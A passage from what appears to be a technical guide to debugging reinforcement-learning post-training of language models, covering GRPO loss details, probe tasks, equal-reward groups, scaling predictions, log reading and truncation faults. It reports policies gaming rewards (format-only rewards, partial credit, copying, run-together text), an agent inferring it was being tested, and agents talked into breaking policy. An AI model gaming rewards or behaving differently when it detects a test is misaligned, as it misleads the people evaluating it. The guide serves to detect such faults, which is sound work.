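Sometimes the code correctly implements a published method that is itself flawed. The original GRPO loss divides each completion's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.6, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.006 in the short answer and −0.0006 in the long one. The loss therefore penalises each token of a long wrong answer less, which can make wrong answers grow longer. TRL has dropped this division from its default loss, so two GRPO implementations can produce different length curves even if neither has a coding error.

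Explanations can also be wrong. The worked example of the KL penalty in the 2023 reproduction adds β times the KL to the reward instead of subtracting it, which, taken literally, would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. Anyone who copies a formula should check it against the code and against a case where the answer is obvious.

These faults limit what a match can show. If a new program reproduces the reference curves, the two programs probably do the same thing, but both may contain the same mistake. The comparison can still locate new faults, because a bug that affects both runs equally can't explain why only one fails. To find shared faults, engineers need a test with a known right answer. The stopping task worked because Hugging Face's engineers knew the best policy, so they did not need to rely on anyone's curves.

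Software updates are as suspect as any other change. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises suspecting the generation engine when curves stop reproducing. If the outputs change after a speed-up, he first checks the KL from the completions that the engine produced in BF16. This check requires saved data from the earlier run, so it helps to record library versions and keep a few batches of completions with their log-probabilities before upgrading anything.

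## Developing with small models and simple rewards

Every comparison with a reference run takes at least one more run, so the length of a run limits how many possible causes an engineer can test. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, the first experiments took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, later ones took 16,000, and the longest run took 100,000. On 1,000 GPUs, these would take about four hours, sixteen hours and four days.

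All of those runs used the same model, and using a smaller one saves much more compute. TRL's quick-start run, with a half-billion-parameter model, takes roughly 190 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of the total for the least compute-intensive experiment above, although the hardware and settings differ.

### Shrinking the model, the task or the reward

A small model is mainly useful for finding faults in the code. If the loss mask covers the prompt, or the generation engine never receives the updated weights, the fault exists at any model size, and a run with a small model reveals it sooner. Small models are much less useful for choosing settings, because the best settings can change with model size.

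When a policy doesn't improve, trying an easier task helps rule out difficulty as the cause. If the policy already solves a third of the problems and still doesn't improve, the task is probably not too hard. Easy tasks also tend to need short answers, which take less time to generate, and Verma estimates that halving generation time nearly halves the total time of a run.

A single reward signal shows whether the policy can learn what the engineer cares about. With several signals, the policy may learn only the easiest one. Suppose a maths reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for putting the answer in a box. The model can't solve the problems yet, but it uses the box in four of eight completions. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so GRPO gives the boxed completions an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if four of the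 eight answers had been correct and formatting had played no part. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a small format reward can still have a large effect.

Once every completion uses the box, they all receive the same format reward, so it no longer affects the advantage. The mean reward stays at 0.2, the maximum format score, and accuracy stays at zero. Verma describes this pattern as a common cause of confusion on community forums.

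PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a general checklist, suggests tracking each reward component separately and perhaps multiplying the components instead of adding them. Verma also recommends multiplying, so that a well-formatted wrong answer gets no reward. But then a model that never answers correctly gets no reward at all. It is simpler to start by rewarding only correctness, on problems that the model sometimes solves.

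### Probe tasks with known answers

A probe task, such as Hugging Face's stopping task, is a training task so simple that the engineer knows the best policy in advance. PyTorch's checklist recommends using such toy problems to reveal extreme bugs.

AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, describes four probes for language models. In the simplest, the prompt never changes and the policy has to produce one fixed digit. In the next, the prompt is a digit, and the correct answer is 1 plus the remainder after dividing that digit by 3, so the correct answer to 7 is 2. Another probe applies the same rule to the sum of two digits. In the last, the policy moves left or right along a line over several turns until it reaches a target.

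These tasks work best when run in order, because each adds one thing that can go wrong. The table also includes AgileRL's older probes for the value function, which only PPO needs, and ends with a real maths task.

| Test | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score one right and one wrong completion by hand, without training | +1 and −1 | A fault in the scorer or in how it reads the answer |
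| Constant reward of 1 (PPO only) | The value function predicts 1 | A fault in the value function's loss |
| Reward that depends only on the prompt (PPO only) | The value function predicts each prompt's reward | The value function isn't learning from its input |
| Fixed prompt, fixed digit | The same digit every time | A fault in sampling, the advantages or the policy update |
| One digit in the prompt | (d mod 3) + 1 | The policy doesn't receive or use the prompt, or the answers don't match the prompts |
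| Two digits in the prompt | The same rule applied to their sum | Part of the prompt is missing, or the model is too weak |
| Movement along a line | The policy reaches the target | Earlier turns are missing, or the reward doesn't reach earlier actions |
| Grade-school maths problems | Accuracy rises quickly, then levels off | A fault in answer extraction, the token limit or the settings |

Suppose a data loader shuffles the prompts but not the stored answers. The fixed-prompt probe would still pass because every answer is the same, but the one-digit probe would fail. The fault must then involve something the first probe didn't use, which leaves far fewer possible causes than knowing only that the run doesn't learn.

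The level at which the reward stops rising can also show whether the policy is using the prompt. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common, the answer to the one-digit probe is 1 for four digits, 2 for three and 3 for the other three. A policy that ignores the prompt can do no better than always answering 1, which is right 40% of the time. AgileRL gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, so this policy's mean reward would be −0.2. A run that settles there has learned the most common answer but isn't using the prompt.

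The two-digit probe is harder to interpret. The best fixed answer is right 34% of the time, and a policy that uses only one of the digits can reach 40%. Those figures are close enough to confuse in a noisy run, so a better test is to hold one digit constant, vary the other, and see whether the answer changes.

Probes can have bugs too. In the three digit tasks, AgileRL gives the positive reward if the right digit appears anywhere in the completion, so a policy that always writes "1 2 3" gets the full reward whatever the prompt is. Some of AgileRL's example scripts measure exact matches separately, which would catch this, and limiting the completion to one token would prevent it. The loose rule can also make a working trainer look broken, because a model whose long completions include all three digits from the start gets +1 every time, and its reward cannot rise.

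A failed probe is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model can't learn to produce one digit, it almost certainly won't learn to write proofs under the same code and settings, though a very low learning rate or too few steps could also explain the failure. A pass covers only the code that the probe uses. For example, one-token answers all have the same length, so they can't reveal a fault in how the trainer handles padding in completions.

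Verma trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers, using GRPO with eight completions per prompt. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 93.0% by step 50 and 94.6% by step 100, then hardly changed up to step 250. If a similar setup doesn't improve accuracy at all, it is worth investigating before moving to a harder task. Improvement is weaker evidence that the setup is correct, because some Qwen models have improved at maths even with random rewards.

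### When every completion gets the same reward

If the model is made smaller but the task isn't made easier, the model may fail every sample in many groups. GRPO and RLOO then have little training signal, because a group with equal rewards gives no gradient.

With a reward of 0 or 1 and independent completions, the probability that a group of G completions all score the same is

$$P(\text{equal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

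where p is the probability of success on that prompt. If p is 1% and G is 8, the second term is 0.99 to the power of 8, or 0.923, and the first is negligible. About 92% of groups contain no success and teach the policy nothing. A batch of eight prompts has 64 completions, and the probability that all 64 fail is 53%, so more than half of the updates would get no gradient from the reward.

Suppose a large model solves 30% of the problems and a small one solves 1%. With eight completions per prompt, all eight get the same reward in about 6% of the large model's groups and 92% of the small model's. An engineer developing on the small model would see almost no learning and might look for a bug in correct code.

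The problem returns when the model gets very good. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups again have equal rewards, this time because every completion is correct. Mean reward distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show how many groups are still useful. Verma therefore recommends logging the share of groups with equal rewards from the first step, with separate figures for all-correct and all-wrong groups.

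The average success rate can also be misleading. If the model always solves 1% of the prompts and never solves the rest, its average is 1% but every group is equal. For any average, differences in difficulty between prompts can only increase the expected share of equal groups, so with an average of 1%, that share is at least 92%.

Verma describes two runs that looked similar but had different explanations. In his first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. Later, a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition maths had zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of its steps. He drafted an order to stop the run, then noticed that the mean reward on the other steps was 0.48 and the model was learning.

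An average of 0.48 means that the model could solve some of the problems fairly often and had almost no chance on others. If every completion had the same chance of success and 70% of groups of eight failed completely, that chance would be about 4.4%. The mean reward in the remaining groups would then be about 0.15, or even lower with more than one group per step. Removing the problems the model almost never solved would have saved a lot of generation.

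Sampling more completions per prompt helps get past this cold start, but it can take many. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs 69 completions to have an even chance of containing a success. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Starting with easier problems also raises it, without changing the model, and the engineer can add harder ones as the model improves. Verma also recommends deciding before launch to stop the run if the first steps produce no mixed groups.

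Another option is partial credit, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. Two wrong answers can then get different scores, so a group of wrong answers can still produce a gradient. But partial credit also gives the policy more ways to raise its score without solving the problem. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's partial-credit reward stayed at around 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

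Khatri and colleagues left groups with equal rewards out of the loss calculation. They also permanently removed any prompt once the policy had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. Each change raised the level at which performance flattened. Neither would have helped Verma's first run, which had no groups with mixed rewards.

### Faults that appear only at scale

Some faults barely show up in a small model. The Adam discrepancy, for example, hardly affected performance on GPT-2 (124 million parameters). On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Hugging Face found that PyTorch's version of Adam caused much larger spikes in reward and KL. In one run the KL reached 17.5, nearly three times the target of 6. An engineer who tested only GPT-2 and checked only the final reward would have missed the problem.

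Mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense models, have a router that chooses which sub-networks process each token. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, and the token's probability may then change a lot even though the weights are the same. Verma suggests checking the largest probability ratio, how evenly the router spreads tokens, and the load on each sub-network. Tests on a small dense model can't reveal a routing fault, so the last test before a large mixture-of-experts run should use a small mixture-of-experts model.

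Khatri and colleagues' experiments show how easily a small test can mislead. The researchers computed the model's final layer in FP32 to reduce the mismatch between the trainer and the generation engine. With their finished recipe, this made little difference to the dense 8-billion-parameter model, so it would have been reasonable to drop it. But it helped when they trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. It had also helped the dense model under their original, less stable recipe, raising the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

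Small errors add up over long completions. Suppose the log-probabilities from the trainer and the engine typically differ by 0.01 on each token, in random directions. Over 30 tokens, the total difference is typically about 0.05, which changes the probability ratio for the whole completion by about 5%. Over 10,000 tokens, it is about 1.0, and the ratio is off by a factor of 2.7, well outside the usual clipping limits. RLOO uses the ratio for the whole completion, so the same code could pass a test on short summaries and fail on long reasoning.

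### Whether small runs predict large ones

Even if the code works at both scales, the best recipe in a small experiment may not be the best in a large one. Khatri and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this for language models, from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training. They fit a curve to the share of held-out problems that the policy solves:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

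Here C is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting performance and A is the level at which performance eventually flattens. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The curves of two recipes can cross. Suppose both start at 0.20 and have a B of 1. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 3,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first is ahead, by 0.41 to 0.36. The curves cross at about 6,100, and after 16,000 the second is ahead, by 0.55 to 0.50. An engineer who compared the two at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run.

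Khatri and colleagues saw this happen. Small batches looked better early, but larger ones overtook them. Raising the completion limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved final performance. Comparing the fitted ceilings helps avoid this mistake. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted its performance at 100,000, and a fit to the first 16,000 hours of the Scout run predicted its performance at 45,000.

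These impressive predictions extrapolate only from the early part of a run to the later part of the same run, and the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the results less stable, while eight GPUs running overnight provide only about 100 GPU-hours. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be noise.

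Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, test prediction from small models to a larger one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on maths problems and modelled the share of wrong answers, L, as

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

where N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) is how efficiently the model learns. If it is 0.1, ten times as much compute reduces the error rate by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%. The slope rises with model size but approaches a limit, $K_{\max}$.

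Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form also fitted Llama 3 models well. This is evidence that small models can help forecast the progress of a larger one, at least in maths, when the algorithm already works. But the forecast took a series of models, each trained three times, so it doesn't show that one small run can be trusted. It also concerned maths problems like those in training. On logic puzzles, performance got worse in the larger models, which a developer watching only a small model would have missed.

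The evidence on choosing settings with small models is less encouraging. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't sample new completions. The best learning rate rose between the two smallest models, then fell as size increased. The ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighbouring sizes.

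The choice of settings made a large difference. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with the best settings would beat the one trained with the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

The smallest model was an especially poor guide. Mahadik and colleagues asked two AI judges to compare answers from models trained with nine combinations of settings. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for every model with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too similar in quality to tell apart. If so, the experiment could not have identified the best settings even for that model.

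DPO avoids many of the problems of online reinforcement learning, such as groups of samples with equal rewards and mismatches between the generation and training engines, so these results may not carry over exactly to online training. They are still a good reason to check a learning rate from a tiny model before using it on a larger one.

Less precise conclusions from small models seem to transfer better to large ones. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide a data budget between supervised examples and preference data. In its experiments, which mostly used DPO, ranges of near-optimal divisions carried over from small to large models more reliably than the single best division. This suggests using a small model to rule out bad values and then testing a few from the remaining range on the large model.

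Information about which problems are worth training on may also transfer from small models to larger ones. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) estimates how much a model can learn from each maths problem and uses the estimates to choose training data. With estimates from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a 4-billion-parameter model needed only 66% as many steps to reach the best accuracy of random selection. With estimates from a 4-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 87.5% as many. Estimates from a different model family helped less.

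Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games. Settings extrapolated from small runs came close to the best ones found by searching at ten times the compute, scoring 32.02 in one game compared with 32.3. But in the other game, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and the authors doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment. Average score was hard to extrapolate, but a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons between agents was much more predictable.

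Instead of using a small model, an engineer can train the large one for a short time. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 20 to 30% of training was already a useful guide to the final ranking. Relying on early rankings is riskier in online reinforcement learning, where small batches can perform better at first but worse later. If the short runs are long enough to fit Khatri and colleagues' curve, the engineer can compare projected ceilings instead of current scores. Otherwise, it is safer to use the runs only to discard settings that are unstable or don't learn at all.

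## Reading sampled outputs

A training curve reduces each batch of completions to a single number, so a new behaviour can spread for a while before the curve shows it. Suppose a batch has 512 completions with an average score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The policy finds a trick that scores 9.0 and uses it in 1% of its completions. The mean rises to 3.06, which is within the sampling noise between batches of about 0.07. But the five or so completions that use the trick have very large advantages, so the optimiser makes the trick more common. Anyone who sorted the batch by score and read the top ten would probably see it straight away.

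Two models can also have the same average score and behave very differently. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same. Only the conversations showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy, for example by granting an undeserved refund.

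### What to log

Reading samples is only useful if the log contains exactly what the model received and what the scorer scored. These often differ from the dataset row and the text on the screen.

| Item to log | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including special tokens | Wrong chat template, missing instructions |
| Token ids (each token's number in the vocabulary) | Stray spaces, padding in place of an end token |
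| Completion before and after post-processing | Code that deletes or alters the answer |
| Each reward component, before weights and signs | One component dominating, a reversed sign |
| Length and stop reason | Completions cut off early |
| Training step and versions of the reward code | Scores that changed because the code changed |

Token ids matter because they can differ between prompts that look identical on a screen. In the Reddit summarisation task, for example, Hugging Face leaves no space after "TL;DR:" because a trailing space changes how the text splits into tokens and can make the model generate strange text.

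A log can also show how the trainer distributes the reward over the tokens. In one summary that Hugging Face logged, the end token correctly gets the reward model's score of 4.50, and every other token gets only its small KL penalty.

Verma saves every completion with its reward components, flags for truncation and parsing errors, and version numbers for the reward code and the answer parser. Engineers can then rescore old completions after a repair without generating new ones. For example, if the parser rejects "1/2" when the stored answer is "0.5", an engineer can run the repaired parser on the saved text and count how many correct answers the old one rejected. To save space, Verma stores a hash of each prompt, a short code that identifies repeats. But nobody can recover the text from a hash, so it is worth keeping one full copy of each prompt as well.

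For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, the log also needs to include what the tools returned. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful behaviour in which error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". The model could work out from this that it was being tested, and researchers discovered the problem only later.

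### Which completions to read

WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* recommends reading high-reward, low-reward and random samples from the latest checkpoint. The highest-scoring completions show which behaviour the run is reinforcing, so tricks tend to appear there first. The lowest-scoring ones can reveal good answers that the scorer wrongly rejected. Only the random ones give a fair idea of how common a behaviour is, though ten random completions from the batch of 512 would have had only about a 10% chance of including the trick.

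For GRPO it also helps to read all the completions for one prompt together, because the advantage depends on the differences between them. If one answer has an advantage of +1.7 and another has −0.6, the reader should be able to see why.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading completions that only just passed or failed, which can show whether the pass mark makes sense. They suggest checking runs where an agent succeeds in suspiciously few steps, because it may have found a shortcut. They also recommend reading tasks with very different results on repeated attempts, and cases where a model solves a hard problem but fails an easier one.

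An engineer can choose about twenty prompts at the start and generate completions to them from every saved checkpoint, beginning with the untrained policy. Because the prompts stay the same, they can't explain a change in the text. Sampling is random, so a change in one completion may still be chance, but the same change across most of the prompts probably means the policy has changed.

Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's Reddit summariser colours each token in the trained models' summaries by how highly the original pretrained model ranked it at that position. A token is blue if it was the pretrained model's first choice, yellow if it was second or third, and red otherwise. Most tokens were blue, so a reader short of time can start with the red ones. Training had mainly changed how summaries began and ended.

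### How many completions to read

If a fault appears in a fraction p of completions, the chance that n random ones include at least one example is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 1% of a model's completions, reading 100 random completions gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance requires reading about 3/p completions, where p is the fraction that have the fault. That is 30 completions for a 10% fault and 3,000 for a 0.1% fault. Someone who reads 300 random completions without seeing a particular fault can therefore be fairly confident that it affects no more than about 1% of the model's completions.

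This assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. If they notice it only half the time, 300 completions give a 78% chance instead of 95%. It also assumes that the completions are independent, which they aren't when the fault comes from the prompt. Suppose a template error affects 1% of prompts, and the 300 completions come from only 20 prompts. The reader then has 20 chances to find the error instead of 300, and the probability drops to 18%. Reading one completion from each of many prompts is therefore a better way to find rare faults than reading many completions from a few.

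Reading a sample also gives only a rough estimate of how common a fault is. If 3 completions out of 100 have it, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. Once a reader knows what to look for, a simple program can often count the fault across the whole log.

### A reversed sign

An OpenAI training run is probably the clearest example of a fault that someone reading the samples would spot at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human labelers chose the best of several continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Refactoring the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

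A reversed reward usually produces gibberish. If the code reverses the whole penalised reward, r − β·KL, it becomes −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The outcome that Ziegler and colleagues describe makes sense if the two reversals cancelled out for the KL, leaving

$$R_{\text{faulty}} = -r(x,y) - \beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}$$

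The policy then looked for the lowest-scoring text that was still natural English.

With the correct signs, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the reference model with each completion's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. With the faulty signs, the multiplier is $e^{-r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model writes cheerful text 30% of the time, neutral text 69% and explicit text 1%, with scores $r$ of 1, 0 and −4. If β is 0.5, the correct objective raises cheerful text to 76%, while the faulty one raises explicit text to about 98%. Gibberish remains rare because the reference model gives it almost no probability.

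In the actual run, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep at the time, so they discovered this only after training had finished.

The curves might not have revealed the problem. The KL penalty was still working, so the KL could have looked normal. If the code logged the reward after the reversal, the reward curve would have risen as in a healthy run. If it logged the reward model's raw score, the curve would have fallen, which is a good reason to log both. But reading a single completion would have revealed the problem. Sorting completions by logged reward would also have revealed it, because the worst text would have been at the top.

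Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler stop a run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers halt the assembly line. A simpler precaution is to read a few completions before leaving a run overnight.

Reading the outputs shows that the objective is backwards, but not where the error is. The same text could result from a bug in the code or from a dataset with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. To tell which, an engineer can give the reward model one plainly good and one plainly bad completion. If it ranks them correctly, the reversal must happen later in the code.

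### Summaries that copied the source

The same paper reports a fault that is much harder to see. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. These models, the "smart copiers" mentioned earlier, copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

The models trained on human feedback did well by most measures. Labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for models that had only supervised fine-tuning.

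A reader has to compare the summaries with their sources to notice the copying, because a copied sentence is usually fluent and true. A log should therefore show the prompt and the completion together.

Comparing the model with a simple baseline would also have raised suspicion. Ziegler and colleagues tried using the first three sentences of the source as the summary. Labelers preferred these summaries to the trained model's 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

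The copying was somewhat selective. On Reddit posts overall, 28% of summaries began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The untrained model skipped greetings too, so skipping them doesn't show that the trained model understood what mattered in a post, though someone who reads only a few examples could think it does.

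Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. They instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The researchers also suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy, in which case the reward model learned this shortcut from them.

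Copying isn't necessarily a fault. When Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a supervised model, copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. A developer who needs reliable summaries might reasonably prefer a model that copies. Reading samples shows what the policy is doing, but the developer still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

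### Words run together

In its 2024 reproduction, Hugging Face trained one-billion-parameter policies using several random seeds. Two runs reached a KL of about 50 and 85, far above the 0 to 10 that its FAQ recommends. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards. Both runs still ended with a higher total reward than the others, so their reward model scores must have been high enough to outweigh the penalty.

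GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. It preferred summaries from the best policy with 6.9 billion parameters nearly 80% of the time.

When the researchers read the summaries, they found text such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The KL had shown that the policy had changed a lot, and the judge had shown that the result was bad, but neither had identified the problem, which was visible in a single line of text. The example also suggests a simple automatic check: logging the longest string of characters without a space.

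A reader can't tell from the text why the reward model liked it. That requires tests of the reward model itself.

### Limits of human reading

People disagree about which completions are good. When two members of Ziegler's team independently chose the best of four completions, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Pairs of hired labelers agreed 38% of the time on positive continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. One reader's opinion that the latest checkpoint is slightly better is therefore weak evidence.

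The reader is often the person who made the last change and hopes it worked, which can bias their judgment. Ziegler and colleagues routinely judged their own models' outputs during development but were uneasy about publishing the results. One remedy is to shuffle completions from the old and new checkpoints together and hide which is which until the reader has judged them all. Another, which Ziegler and colleagues propose, is to describe what is wrong with a completion instead of rating it, because two people may agree that a particular defect is present even if they disagree about which defect is worst.

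Even a careful reader can miss some faults because the text is plausible. In its summary of the post about the loud television and "Gangnam Style", Hugging Face's one-billion-parameter policy wrote that the writer's mother woke them with a racket that shook the walls and then shut off the internet. In the post, the writer's own music shook the walls, in revenge, which the summary leaves out. A larger reward model still gave the summary 1.33, almost exactly the score of the accurate human-written one. Someone who read only the summary would probably have missed the error too.

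Errors in code can also be hard to spot by reading. *9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs* describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO. Logged samples revealed overlong completions and sudden switches of language, which any reader would notice. But when the reward covered only formatting, the model produced neat code that often failed to run. Running the code is the reliable way to check it, and checking a maths answer similarly requires solving the problem independently.

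Length is the other big obstacle. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 250 words a minute, 200,000 tokens of English would take roughly ten hours to read, so reading 300 samples, which was manageable for short summaries, isn't feasible. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. They suggest reading about five turns before and after an important event, such as an error.

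### Using models to search transcripts

Since 2025, several tools have used language models to search transcripts that are too long or too numerous for people to read. They include Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute uses. An engineer describes a behaviour, and the model looks for it in each transcript. So far, researchers have mostly used them to evaluate finished agents, but the tools can search training logs in the same way.

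*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent to examine agents on a customer-service benchmark and found a serious fault. One agent in the benchmark's official code had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and they then removed its results.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline test in more detail, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models read each transcript alongside the official answer and judged whether the agent had actually succeeded, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had faults in the other eight.

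The test's score is the chance that an agent completes a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty ones. If someone trained a model on the faulty tasks, nearly every completion would fail, and the tasks would look too hard for the model. Because this method starts with failures, it is better at finding good work that the grader marked wrong than bad work that it marked right.

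Less is documented about what the tools miss. Dubois and colleagues describe searching transcripts from a cybersecurity test for refusals. They first looked for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but manual reading showed that some models had clearly refused without using any of them. Language models can recognise refusals that don't use those words, but they make different errors. They often struggle with long transcripts and can overlook material in the middle. They are better at detecting openly stated cheating than subtle signs of it. Sometimes they report content that isn't there, or start carrying out the agent's task instead of judging it.

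Asking for a quotation or line number with every finding makes invented content easier to catch. Docent's reports now do something similar by citing every run behind each claim, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. But citations don't help find cases that the model never flagged.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked Docent by reading a sample of the transcripts the tool had flagged. This measures precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, but not how many real cases the tool missed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, and a tool flags 100 transcripts, 95 of which have it. The tool's precision is 95%, but it has missed 105 of the 200 faulty transcripts.

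Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading some of the transcripts that the tool did not flag. In this example, about 1.1% of the unflagged transcripts contain the fault, so reading 300 of them would give a 96% chance of finding at least one missed case. If the transcripts are too long to read that many, an engineer can first test the tool on a small set with known faults.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a model judging another model's work also needs a judge, and so on forever. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a poor agent can still be a decent reader. That seems plausible, but their airline result doesn't test it, because people checked every task the models had judged. For now, the evidence supports using model judges to decide what a person should read first.

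## Truncation and post-processing faults

The scorer may receive something different from the policy output shown in the log. Before scoring, code wraps the prompt in a template, stops generation at a limit or marker, converts tokens to text, pads the batch and looks for a final answer. A fault in any of these steps can give a good completion a bad score, and training then makes such completions less likely.

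| Step | Possible fault | Visible sign | Isolating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template and prompt | Wrong template, or a cut that removes the instruction | The untrained model answers badly or continues the prompt | Score the untrained model on the same problems with each template |
| Token limit | Right answers run out of room | Many completions have exactly the maximum length | Let the same completions continue under a higher limit and score them again |
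| Stop marker | The marker occurs in ordinary text, or the cut never happens | Completions end mid-sentence below the limit, or run on into unrelated text | Score the text before and after the cut |
| Decoding and re-encoding | The trainer gets different tokens from those the policy sampled | The trainer and the engine disagree sharply at a few tokens, often near tool calls | Decode and re-encode saved token ids, then compare |
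| Padding | Padding hides the end token or shifts the position of the score | A completion's score depends on how the batch pads it | Score one completion with padding on the left, then on the right |
| Answer extraction | A right answer in an unexpected form scores 0 | Plainly right completions earn nothing | Give the scorer the stored answer, rewritten in equivalent forms |

None of these tests needs a training run, and most take a few minutes on saved completions.

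### Templates and shortened prompts

A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Wolfe's *GRPO++*, an overview of GRPO improvements, describes tests of templates on base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Qwen2.5 models performed about 60% better with no template, while DeepSeek-V3-Base performed very poorly without the right one.

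After reinforcement learning, most templates led to similar results. This makes a wrong template easy to miss, because the reward curve climbs steeply even when the policy is only recovering performance lost to the template. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model under the untrained model's best template shows more fairly how much training added. The policy may also fail to recover fully, as final performance could suffer when a mismatched template is combined with a narrow training set.

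Shortening a long prompt can also remove the instruction. In its 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's Reddit summariser, Hugging Face limited prompts to 512 tokens. When a prompt was longer, the code deleted the last paragraph of the post, which shortened one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Keeping only the first 512 tokens would have deleted the "TL;DR:" at the end, and the model would probably have continued the post instead of summarising it.

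### A model that never learned to stop

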